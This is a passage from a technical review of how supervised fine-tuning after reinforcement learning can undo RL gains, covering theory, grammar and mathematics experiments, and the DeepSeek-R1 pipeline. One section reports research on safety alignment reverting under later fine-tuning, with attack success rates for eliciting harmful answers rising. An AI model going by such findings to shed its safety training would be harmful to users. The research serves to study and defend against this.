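| Wrong, concise | 0.55 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.550 | 0.088 |
| Wrong, verbose | 0.05 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.369 | 0.059 |

The weights sum to Z = 6.235. RL raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.85 and verbosity from 0.10 to 0.50. The expected reward is accuracy plus verbosity here, so it rises from 0.50 to 1.35.

Actual training seldom reaches the exact optimum. At the β of 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, one extra point of reward would multiply an output's weight at the optimum by e^25, or about 72 billion. An RL run stops long before its probabilities become that extreme, so a theorem about the optimum describes the direction of training more than its final result.

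### Why RL raises the SFT loss

For the theorem about SFT followed by RL, Niu and colleagues assume that the first stage fits its data perfectly, so that the cold-start model gives every output the probability it has in the data. This model then serves as the reference policy. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives the loss on any one output after RL:

$$-\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\log Z(x).$$

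Averaged over the data, the SFT loss therefore changes by

$$C=\log Z(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)].$$

C cannot be negative, by Jensen's inequality. The exponential function curves upwards, so Z, the average of e^(r/β) under the reference policy, is at least as large as e raised to the average of r/β. Taking logarithms gives log Z ≥ E[r]/β, so C ≥ 0. C is zero only if every output that the reference policy can produce has the same reward, in which case RL has nothing to learn. In the four-output case, C is log 6.235 − 0.5/0.5, or 0.83.

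The result is correct but unsurprising. A model that already fits the data perfectly has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any change to the model must raise it. C is the KL divergence from the reference policy to the RL optimum.

The conclusion can fail if the fit is not perfect. Suppose every reference example is accurate and concise, but the cold-start model produces such an output only 35% of the time. If RL raises this to 41.5%, the SFT loss falls from 1.05 (−log 0.35) to 0.88 (−log 0.415). RL has then moved the model closer to the reference data, even though it has also made the model verbose. Most recovery passes are closer to this case, since their reference data are normally better than what the model can write.

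### The converse theorem and its missing step

For RL followed by SFT, Niu and colleagues write J(π) for the expected reward without the KL penalty. They assume that SFT moves the model away from the RL checkpoint by a KL divergence between a and A, with a > 0. By their theorem, J then falls by at least some positive constant.

The proof depends on a growth condition. It requires some λ > 0 such that every policy π within the permitted distance satisfies

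$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_{\text{RL}})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{RL}}).$$

In words, the RL checkpoint is at a peak of expected reward, and every step away from it lowers that reward. Given this condition, the theorem follows in one line, with a loss of at least aλ. Niu and colleagues do say beforehand that they assume a maximum with this kind of curvature, but their formal assumption limits only the size of the move. The proof then presents the growth condition as a consequence of that assumption, but it does not follow from it. They do not derive the condition, which contains nearly the whole conclusion.

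The two objectives also differ. RL with a KL penalty maximises J_β, whose optimum need not maximise J. In the four-output case, always writing an accurate, verbose summary gives the highest expected reward, 2, whereas π* gives 1.35. Suppose a short supervised pass changes 5% of all outputs from wrong and concise to accurate and concise. The KL divergence from the RL checkpoint is only about 0.02, yet the expected reward rises to 1.40, although the theorem implies that it must fall.

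This example is typical. Expected reward is a weighted average, so shifting probability from a lower-scoring output to a higher-scoring one always raises it. The KL penalty keeps some probability on every output the reference policy can produce, so such a shift is possible unless all those outputs have the same reward.

Dropping the penalty is not enough to make the condition hold. If RL did reach the highest possible expected reward, every output the model still produces would have the top score, and SFT could redistribute probability among those outputs without lowering the reward. A neural network cannot produce every conceivable distribution, so any small change to its weights might still lower the expected reward. Niu and colleagues would have to show this for a particular network and dataset.

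For the regularised objective, no growth condition is needed. The identity derived above gives the exact loss from moving to any policy π:

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

If RL has reached π*, every recovery pass that changes the model lowers J_β by this amount. But J_β includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so part of the decrease can come from a larger penalty rather than a lower reward.

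Niu and colleagues also prove a weaker result that is more useful for planning a pass. If the reward always lies between −R and R and SFT moves the model by a KL divergence of at most B, the expected reward can rise by at most R√(2B). The same argument gives the same limit for a fall. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a KL divergence of 0.01, a recovery pass could therefore change the average reward by at most about 0.14. The bound is loose, and using it requires measuring KL divergence from the RL checkpoint, whereas most RL software tracks divergence from the reference policy.

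### Three repairs of the same model

The four-output case also shows why the fall in reward is a poor measure of what the model loses in a recovery pass. Three hypothetical passes start from the same RL checkpoint.

| Model | Accuracy | Verbosity | Expected reward | J_β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RL checkpoint | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.92 |
| Only verbosity restored | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
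| Reference policy refitted | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fitted to accurate, concise examples | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Restoring only verbosity means keeping the RL checkpoint's accuracy at each length (0.82 for concise outputs and 0.88 for verbose ones) and returning the mixture to nine concise outputs for each verbose one. This lowers the reward by 0.42, almost a third, of which 0.40 comes from removing unwanted verbosity and only 0.02 from lost accuracy. Refitting the reference policy also brings verbosity back to 0.10, but it loses the accuracy gained in RL, returning accuracy to 0.40.

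A pass that fits accurate, concise examples perfectly makes every output accurate. Its reward is still lower than the RL checkpoint's, and its J_β is the lowest in the table because the policy is far from the reference policy and so incurs a large KL penalty. A fall in proxy reward or in the regularised objective therefore does not show a loss of meaning. The pass may have lost the whole accuracy gain, lost almost none of it, or improved on it, and we need a separate measure of accuracy to distinguish these cases.

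The calculation is incomplete because SFT has no setting for changing verbosity alone, and short reference examples may omit facts. It also treats the RL checkpoint as the exact optimum.

Most importantly, the case leaves out generalisation to new inputs. It has one input and four outputs, whereas a real pass trains the model on some inputs and the model is then used on others. A cold-start model can reproduce the right answers to its training inputs and still be wrong 60% of the time on new ones. Another epoch on the same examples might therefore make the model's answers to those inputs perfect but return it to its old accuracy on new inputs. Or it might teach a concise style that carries over to new inputs without changing accuracy. The formulas can't predict which would happen, because that depends on how a weight update for one input affects the others.

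Researchers disagree about how well SFT generalises. *Capsule Lens* (2026) cites work by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which SFT tended to memorise its training data while RL generalised to unseen variants of a task. It also cites Ren and colleagues (2026), who found that generalisation depends on the optimisation settings, the data and the model's ability.

### The grammar-judgement test

Niu and colleagues tested both theorems by training Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. The sentences came from the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a set of 10,657 examples that Warstadt, Singh and Bowman collected from the linguistics literature for *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018). "They can sing" is acceptable, but "many evidence was provided" is not. During GRPO, the model earned a reward of +1 if its answer matched the label and −1 otherwise.

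When they ran SFT for two epochs and then GRPO, the SFT loss on the test set jumped as soon as RL began and eventually exceeded that of the untrained base model, which is consistent with the theorem. But the loss can rise without the judgements getting worse, because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A model that always gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.7 would be right about 70% of the time on this corpus, with a loss of about 0.61. A model that is right 80% of the time but gives each answer it chooses a probability of 0.99 would have a higher loss, about 0.93.

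To test the converse, Niu and colleagues ran GRPO until it converged and then ran two epochs of SFT. The RL reward was strict about format, and the model wrote its labels slightly differently after SFT. To avoid counting a change of format as a loss of accuracy, they searched the model's whole output for "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and scored the last one found. The reward still dropped sharply when SFT began. It ended near 0.343, below the base model's 0.385.

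With this reward, accuracy is (1 + reward)/2, so the results can be compared with others on CoLA. The figures for BERT, a small language model from 2018, and for the share of acceptable sentences come from *QFrCoLA* (2025), which compares collections like CoLA across languages.

| Judge | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "acceptable" | 69.3% | 0.385 |
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | 69.3% | 0.385 |
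| Qwen3-0.6B after GRPO and SFT | 67.2% | 0.343 |
| BERT after fine-tuning on CoLA | 83.6% | 0.672 |
| Linguistics students, on 200 sentences | 86.1% | 0.722 |

The base model scored the same as a judge that calls every sentence acceptable, at least on the 527-sentence development set that *QFrCoLA* used. Niu and colleagues may have tested on a different selection, but close to 70% of sentences are acceptable throughout the corpus. Warstadt and colleagues warned that accuracy overstates the ability of a judge that favours the more common label, so they also reported a correlation measure that scores a constant answer as zero. Without that measure, it is unclear whether the base model could judge grammar at all. The final model scored 2 percentage points lower than the base model, a difference of about 11 sentences out of 527, which could be due to chance. The comparison with the base model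 therefore adds little evidence beyond the sharp drop from the RL checkpoint.

That drop is evidence that SFT can quickly undo what RL taught. The reward in this task is accuracy, so the fall cannot be a harmless loss of padding. But it is odd evidence for the theorem. Niu and colleagues attribute the loss to mismatched objectives, yet the SFT targets appear to be the same labels that the reward checks, so a model that learned them well would earn more reward. The BERT model reached almost 84% after four epochs on CoLA's training sentences. Two epochs of SFT left a larger model below 70%, which suggests a problem with the SFT itself, such as a poor learning rate or prompt format.

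A control trained with SFT but no RL would help to decide. Niu and colleagues had already trained one for their other experiment by giving the base model two epochs of SFT, but they report only its loss, not its accuracy. If that model also scores about 67%, the SFT leads to the same poor result with or without RL. If it scores 80%, the order of training matters in some way that the theorem does not describe.

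### Elasticity and the speed of reversion

The theorems don't cover how fast a model loses what it has learned. In an earlier paper, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues proposed that quick reversals are due to elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to its pre-training behaviour when trained further on a small amount of other data.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so the compression rate measures how well the model fits a dataset. They consider a model trained jointly on a large pre-training dataset, a small fine-tuning dataset and a still smaller third dataset that acts as a disturbance. Under an assumption about how the probabilities in each dataset are distributed, the disturbance worsens the fit to each of the other two in inverse proportion to that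 dataset's size. If the pre-training data are 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data worsens roughly 1,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The rebound experiments used SFT to train Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B first on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. In models trained on more positive or safe examples, scores for positive sentiment or safety fell faster at first, then more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training.

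On this account, a short recovery pass should easily restore fluent language, because the model learned it from an enormous amount of pre-training text. But the model should also easily lose a skill it learned in a brief RL run, because that skill comes from much less training. This is an analogy, since the theorem concerns datasets that a model fits jointly, and RL has no fixed set of target outputs.

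In a follow-up, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) describe the reversal step by step. They track the probability that a model's output has some desired property, and split each SFT update into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current distribution. The rebound is stronger when the model's outputs with that property are concentrated on a few wordings. In their experiments, models that had learned safety from templated answers lost it faster than models that had learned from varied ones, even when the later training data was unrelated to safety. If RL concentrates a model on a few successful outputs, as some researchers cited in *Capsule Lens* argue, the gains from RL might revert quickly for the same reason.

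Huang and colleagues also found that reversal works in both directions, since a model trained into harmful behaviour returned to normal after a few steps of SFT on harmless data. A model returned to data from an earlier stage relearned the behaviour faster the longer that stage had lasted. They had matched the models' scores before this retraining, so the difference came from a trace that was not visible in their behaviour. They note that elasticity does not account for this. Such a trace could explain why a single epoch on the cold-start data might be enough to restore format, as in the Thai recovery pass. But all of their experiments used SFT at every stage, and they leave RL for future work.

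The choice of examples also affects reversion. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two instruction-following models on 3,000 examples from a general dataset, chosen by how large a weight update each example would cause. The examples with the largest updates were mostly short-answer tasks, whose target answers were shorter than what the models usually wrote. Training on them moved the models closer to their pre-trained versions than training on medium-update examples. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the large-update examples and to 5.8% with the medium-update ones.

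A recovery pass for a verbose model consists largely of such mismatches. The examples that correct length most strongly may therefore also be the most likely to reverse other training. Across three models, Bach and colleagues found that training on the examples that produced the smallest updates preserved safety best but lowered performance on the new task by 0.8 to 1.9 points. They measured safety in models whose format did not need repair, so we cannot tell from their figures how much of an RL gain would be preserved by choosing examples with small updates.

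## Competition mathematics: supervised training after reinforcement learning lost most of the gain

The grammar test did not report accuracy for a model trained by SFT alone, so it could not show whether the problem was the supervised training itself or the order of the stages. In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) included this control in a competition mathematics experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and RL in both orders, and SFT after RL removed more than three quarters of the gain from RL.

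### The same two stages in both orders

The June 2025 version of the paper gives the average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. The averages agree with the scores it lists for the individual sets.

| Training | Average accuracy | Gain over the base model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.0 | |
| SFT | 47.3 | 13.3 |
| RL | 49.4 | 15.4 |
| RL, then SFT | 37.4 | 3.4 |
| RL, then SFT with a KL constraint | 38.3 | 4.3 |
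| SFT, then RL | 52.5 | 18.5 |

The supervised stage removed 12.0 of the 15.4 points gained in RL (78%), or 11.1 points (72%) with the KL constraint. Losses this large are unlikely to be due to chance. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) repeated their own training of the same base model with three random seeds, and the average mathematics score had a standard deviation well under a point.

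After SFT, the RL checkpoint scored ten points below the control, the base model after SFT alone, which scored 47.3. If SFT had simply replaced the effects of RL with its own, the two scores should have been close. The RL checkpoint therefore lost most of its own gain and also failed to learn most of what the base model learned from the supervised data. Niu and colleagues' theorem does not explain this second failure, because it predicts only that SFT after RL will lower the reward.

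The KL constraint tied the model to the base model rather than the RL checkpoint, so it penalised the changes that RL had made. A constraint meant to protect the gain would measure distance from the RL checkpoint, but Fu and colleagues did not try one. The 38.3 is also uncertain because its row is almost identical to another in the paper, for SFT with a KL constraint and no prior RL. The constraint may have been strong enough to make the two models converge, or one of the rows may be mislabelled.

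### A full retraining on another model's solutions

The supervised data consisted of about 46,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Fu and colleagues list three epochs in batches of 128, which comes to about 1,080 steps, but elsewhere they give 500 steps for all their experiments. Even at 500 steps, the model trained on 64,000 solutions, counting repeats, whereas the Thai recovery pass used 10,000 short titles once each.

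The difference in the amount of text is even larger. The Thai titles total about 1.6 million characters, while the mathematics stage trained on hundreds of millions of tokens, because a single DeepSeek-R1 solution often runs to several thousand tokens. That stage fully retrained the model on another model's way of solving problems, so it is poor evidence about what a short pass would do.

The supervised stage in the ordering experiment was long but also rather ineffective, which may explain part of the ten-point shortfall. Limozin and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000005, a tenth of the rate in comparable work. When Limozin's group repeated SFT on the base model with these settings, the model averaged 48.3 over six tests, against 53.8 with better-tuned settings.

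But a higher learning rate might not have preserved more of the RL gain. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared how much SFT and RL damage a model's performance on tasks outside the training data. SFT usually needed a high learning rate to do well on its target task, which often caused severe forgetting on other tasks. With a lower rate, the model forgot less but never did as well on the target task, even after more epochs. In the mathematics experiment, a higher rate might have raised the final score without preserving anything from RL, by replacing the methods the model learned in RL more completely with DeepSeek-R1's.

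### Entropy and the reach of each update

Fu and colleagues explain the loss through entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. If the model gives token v the probability p_v, the entropy at that position is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

Fu and colleagues found that entropy was low after RL, when the model put most of its probability on a few continuations. Entropy jumped when SFT began and levelled off after about 90 steps. For scale, a model that gives one token a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.11, while a model that divides its probability equally among four tokens has an entropy of 1.39.

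At 128 solutions per batch, 90 steps cover about 11,500 solutions, a quarter of the first epoch. Measured by entropy, most of the disturbance came early. The Thai pass used a similar number of examples, so stopping the mathematics pass at 10,000 examples would not have prevented the jump in entropy. But higher entropy does not necessarily mean a loss of ability, because a model that learns a second good way to phrase a step becomes less certain of its next token without getting worse at mathematics. The entropy curve shows when SFT disrupted the policy, but we need accuracy at the same steps to know when it did harm.

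They also compared token probabilities before and after each kind of training. SFT shifted probabilities across the whole response, while RL shifted them at only a few tokens. The gradients make this plausible. Let z_v be the raw score from which the model calculates p_v, and let y be the target token. The SFT loss changes with each score as follows:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v=y].$$

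The term **1**[v = y] is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. An update therefore raises the target's score in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. Before clipping, GRPO uses the same expression multiplied by the advantage, with y sampled from the model.

Suppose the model gives its favoured token a probability of 0.98. In RL it nearly always samples that token, and the gradient on the token's logit is only 0.02 times the advantage. If a DeepSeek-R1 solution continues with a token to which the model gives 0.01, the corresponding gradient in SFT is 0.99, about fifty times as large as in RL with an advantage of 1. RL therefore mostly changes predictions where the model was undecided, whereas SFT on unfamiliar text also produces large gradients where the model was confident. Low entropy after RL makes it more likely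 that the SFT text will contradict a confident prediction.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, found a matching difference in the weights. SFT changed the weights much more than RL did in every layer. When the researchers randomly undid half of each model's total weight change, the RL model's average score fell from 35.5 to 29.9, but the SFT model's fell only from 29.3 to 28.4. They infer that RL makes small changes that nearly all matter, and that SFT overwrites them with larger, partly redundant changes. The size of the changes alone doesn't prove overwriting, because a large change may leave the directions that matter to RL untouched.

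### Training on both losses at once

Fu and colleagues combined the two stages into one. Their method, also called SRFT, applies the SFT and RL losses in the same batch and uses the model's current entropy to set their weights. When entropy is high, the SFT loss gets less weight, so the supervised data disturb the policy less. The weighting probably matters, because in a preliminary test in *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025), adding the two losses with a fixed weight of 1 gave lower rewards than RL alone.

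The case for SRFT over ordinary SFT followed by RL has since weakened. With well-tuned SFT, Limozin and colleagues' two-stage models averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with the 53.2 reported for SRFT. SRFT still did better on three tests outside mathematics, scoring 62.5 against 59.9. These results cast doubt on the quality of the supervised stage that Fu and colleagues ran after RL. But because they come from models that had SFT before RL, they do not show that a better supervised stage afterward would preserve the gains from RL.

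### Where in the learning curve a short pass stops

A short pass on unfamiliar text may end at the worst possible time. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and tracked its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They divide the curve into three phases:

- **Shift:** accuracy falls as the new text disrupts the model's habits. During training the model always continues from DeepSeek-R1's text, but in use it must continue from its own half-changed text, which makes the disruption worse.
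- **Readaptation:** the model learns the new style well enough to use it, and accuracy rises above the starting level.
- **Overfitting:** accuracy slips again, and the outputs become less varied.

Zhang and colleagues also compared one epoch of SFT with the best supervised model they found by varying the learning rate and the number of epochs. They trained Qwen on 5,000 mathematics solutions and a smaller Llama model on 500 examples of tool use, where a model must write correct calls to other software. The AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning.

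| Model | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use | Tokens per mathematics answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 | 659 |
| One epoch | 42.5 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 9,966 |
| Best supervised model | 55.9 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 38.4 | 69.8 | 8,442 |

One epoch in mathematics is about 78 updates, and its effects on accuracy were small and mixed. An AIME has 30 problems, so the drop from 11.7 to 8.5 amounts to about one problem. The loss in tool use is much clearer, and it came after only about five updates. The last row somewhat overstates the best model's performance, because Zhang and colleagues chose that model by its test score. Still, the gap between one epoch and the best model is large enough to show that a brief pass can disrupt a model's old behavior before it has fully learned the new behavior.

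Answer length shows the same thing. After one epoch the model wrote 9,966 tokens per mathematics answer, compared with 6,132 in DeepSeek-R1's own solutions, so it had picked up the long style before learning when to stop. In evaluations that followed the protocol of Fu and colleagues and similar papers, Limozin and colleagues cut answers off at 8,192 tokens. Many answers from a model at this stage would hit such a limit before reaching a result and be marked wrong. Some of the loss in the ordering experiment may therefore have come from unfinished answers rather than worse mathematics. That would not by itself explain why the base model did better with the same solutions.

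Fu and colleagues' supervised stage ran for enough updates that it should have been well past the initial dip. Yet it finished at 37.4, so the RL checkpoint either readapted much more slowly than Zhang and colleagues' model or never fully readapted. How performance dips and recovers also depends on the data. A recovery pass that reuses the cold-start data, as the Thai one did, returns the model to a style it has already learned, so the dip could be shallow or absent. Fu and colleagues' model, by contrast, had never trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions before its RL stage.

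The choice of teacher affects the damage even when both teachers write good solutions. Zhang and colleagues got better tool use from SFT followed by RL when the examples came from a weaker teacher with a more familiar style (77.7, against 76.1 with DeepSeek-R1). In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on solutions from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which matched the teacher more closely. For a recovery pass, these results favour reference data that stays close to the checkpoint's usual style except where it corrects faults.

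### Little to repair and much to lose

The reward in the ordering experiment was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Mentioning more facts or using a favoured phrase could not raise it, so it left much less room for over-optimisation than the Thai reranker did. RL can still damage the layout around a correct answer, as the small arithmetic experiment showed, but Fu and colleagues were testing which order of training gives the best mathematics results, not using SFT to repair such damage.

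RL may have improved the form of the answers. When Yuan and colleagues trained the same Qwen base model with GRPO, its average answer shrank from 2,408 tokens to 653, while their SFT model averaged 10,166. If the aim is to restore brevity, DeepSeek-R1's solutions are an odd choice of reference data for a checkpoint that already writes concisely.

Form and meaning are also harder to separate in mathematics. A model can shorten a Thai title without changing the facts, because the title only reports what the model has already taken from the source. In a mathematical solution, the model uses each written step to work out the next, so a change in style can change the answer. Retraining a model to reason like DeepSeek-R1 interferes directly with the skill that RL improved. A pass that only restored the tags around the final answer would be much less likely to interfere with that skill.

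Such a repair should also need far less data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores. According to the survey, this result suggests that SFT may mainly teach format. If so, the 46,000 solutions were thousands of times more than a format repair requires, and training on them risked the RL gain without any benefit to format.

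### Replications and a partial counterexample

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have rerun the reversed order with better-tuned SFT or a short supervised pass. Yuan and colleagues cite Fu and colleagues' result as a practical reason for putting SFT first, but do not repeat the experiment. The debate in the 2026 survey is mostly about whether SFT helps a later RL stage and whether mixing the two works better. The evidence for the 78% loss is therefore limited to one model, one set of solutions and one weakly tuned supervised stage.

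Yuan and colleagues provide evidence that SFT can follow RL without ruining its gains. Their method, MIFO, alternates RL with small supervised stages. During RL it collects questions that the model usually gets wrong, together with correct solutions from a stronger source, and the next supervised stage trains on them. To limit the damage, MIFO computes the SFT loss only on the tokens where the model is most uncertain, and it freezes the weights that changed most during RL until the supervised stage is over.

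| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Average score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 33.0 | 913 |
| Alternating RL and SFT | 34.0 | 4,421 |
| Alternating, loss on uncertain tokens only | 39.2 | 3,246 |
| Alternating, with frozen weights | 38.4 | 4,490 |
| Alternating, with both restrictions | 40.0 | 2,518 |

Even without the restrictions, small supervised stages did not lower the final score below that of RL alone. Each restriction added more than four points, which fits the idea that ordinary SFT had been overwriting something useful. On the 7B model that Fu and colleagues used, MIFO averaged 54.3, compared with 45.5 for RL alone, and it used 1.5% as much supervised data as SRFT.

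But RL resumes after each of these supervised stages and can repair whatever they damage, while no RL follows a final recovery pass. The scores also don't separate preserved skill from new skill, because the supervised solutions teach the model to answer questions it could not answer before. Freezing the weights that RL changed most would be easy to try in a final recovery pass, but it could also preserve bad habits. If RL taught a model to include more facts and to write run-on sentences through the same weights, freezing them would preserve both.

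## DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3: supervised stages built from the trained model's own answers

In the competition mathematics experiment, the supervised stage taught an RL checkpoint to write like a different model, and it erased most of the gain from RL. For the reasoning models they released in 2025, DeepSeek and the Qwen team instead sampled solutions from their own RL checkpoints, kept the good ones, mixed them with other data and ran SFT. DeepSeek trained the base model on this mixture, while the Qwen team trained the RL checkpoint, so only the Qwen stage is a recovery pass in the strict sense.

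### R1-Zero's reasoning and its faults

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, without any SFT beforehand. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning inside a pair of tags. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They named the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

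DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one solution. After reasoning, it gave only the answer, with no explanation for the user. Guo and colleagues suspect that it mixed languages because its pre-training text was mostly in those two.

The KL penalty could do little to stop this. Its coefficient was 0.001, so a foreign word that RL had made 200 times as probable would lower the reward by about 0.005, compared with the full point given for a correct answer. The team also replaced the reference policy with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty never measured the total distance from the base model.

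### Five models and their starting weights

DeepSeek-R1 came out of a longer pipeline, with three intermediate models that the team calls Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Model | Starting weights | Training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | RL for correct answers and tags |
| Dev1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT on thousands of rewritten R1-Zero solutions |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | RL with an added reward for using one language |
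| Dev3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT on 804,745 examples, mostly solutions from Dev2 |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL for correct answers, one language and human preferences |

To make the data for Dev1, Guo and colleagues sampled several R1-Zero solutions for each of a few thousand problems. They kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and filtered out repetition and mixed languages. They then had DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, rewrite the reasoning and the final explanation, instructing it to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. Human annotators rewrote some solutions in a more conversational style, a language model imitated their examples, and annotators checked the results. The data therefore kept R1-Zero's reasoning steps but changed much of their wording.

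The data for Dev3 were closer to the RL checkpoint's own text. The team sampled several solutions per problem from Dev2, kept only the correct ones, and discarded any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 examples, some of them from DeepSeek-V3's training data, covered writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering.

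Both SFT stages trained DeepSeek-V3-Base for two to three epochs each. R1 therefore has none of the weight changes that RL made in R1-Zero or Dev2, and those models influenced it only through the text they produced. This is distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The team used the same 800,000 examples to distil six smaller models.

Retraining the base model avoids the main difficulty of a recovery pass, which is reversing the unwanted behavior the RL checkpoint has learned. However, the base model has to learn the useful reasoning from scratch. At an average of 5,355 tokens per example, one epoch covers about 4.3 billion tokens, and the whole stage takes roughly 12,600 to 18,900 updates in batches of 128. A recovery pass of a few hundred updates could not teach a base model that much.

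### The reward for using one language

In both RL stages after R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues added a language-consistency reward, which is simply the share of the words in the reasoning that belong to the target language:

$$r^{\text{lang}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}.$$

A solution with 10% of its words in the wrong language loses 0.1 in reward. Switching languages would still increase the average reward if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. But when the solutions in a GRPO group are all correct or all wrong, the accuracy reward cancels out and language alone can decide the advantages. So the pressure to keep to one language should be strongest on problems that the model always or never solves.

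To measure how this reward affects performance, the team ran RL with and without it on a distilled model with seven billion parameters. The share of words in the target language gradually fell without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were comparable with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. This model was about a hundredth the size of R1, so the reward may have affected R1's performance differently.

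The same test also shows that training on clean reference data before RL does not prevent language mixing. The small model was trained on the same cold-start data as DeepSeek-R1, yet its reasoning still drifted into a second language once RL began. The team also reports frequent mixing in the final RL stage, which started from a model trained on filtered text. The finished R1 might still reason in English when the question was in a language other than English or Chinese.

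### Scores through the DeepSeek-R1 pipeline

Guo and colleagues tested all five models. In the table below, CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. C-Eval is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in Chinese. IF-Eval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, many of them about format. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare the tested model's answers with those of another model.

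| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| C-Eval | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

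Much of what a model learns through RL can evidently be passed to another model through text. Training the base model on a few thousand rewritten solutions raised its AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0, about 70% of the way to R1-Zero's 77.9. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the small size of the dataset. Dev3, which was trained on far more data, scored slightly higher on the AIME than Dev2, the RL checkpoint that supplied its reasoning examples, and 6.1 points higher on IF-Eval.

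Several things changed between Dev2 and Dev3, so these gains don't isolate the effect of cleaning up the text. The developers restarted from different weights, included problems that Dev2 had not seen in RL, and added 200,000 non-reasoning examples. They credit those examples, along with software engineering data, for the better AlpacaEval score and a rise from 25.6 to 44.8 on a code-editing test.

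However, the retrained model scored 5.5 points lower than Dev2 on C-Eval and 3.3 points lower on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The final RL stage raised these scores to 91.8 and 30.1, respectively. Because the C-Eval scores of Dev2 and the finished R1 barely differ, comparing only those two models could suggest that the supervised stage did no harm.

The finished R1 was more readable than R1-Zero but still scored 9.3 points lower on CNMO and 4.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond. It scored higher on AIME and LiveCodeBench. The table cannot establish whether the lower scores were due to the style of R1's reasoning, the language reward or some other difference.

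The evidence that readability improved is weaker than the evidence about reasoning. Guo and colleagues do not report how much language mixing occurred at each stage, or any readability rating for the reasoning. For AlpacaEval, they gave the judge only the final explanation, to reduce its bias towards length. R1-Zero's low score there partly reflects its bare answers, and does not measure language switching in the reasoning.

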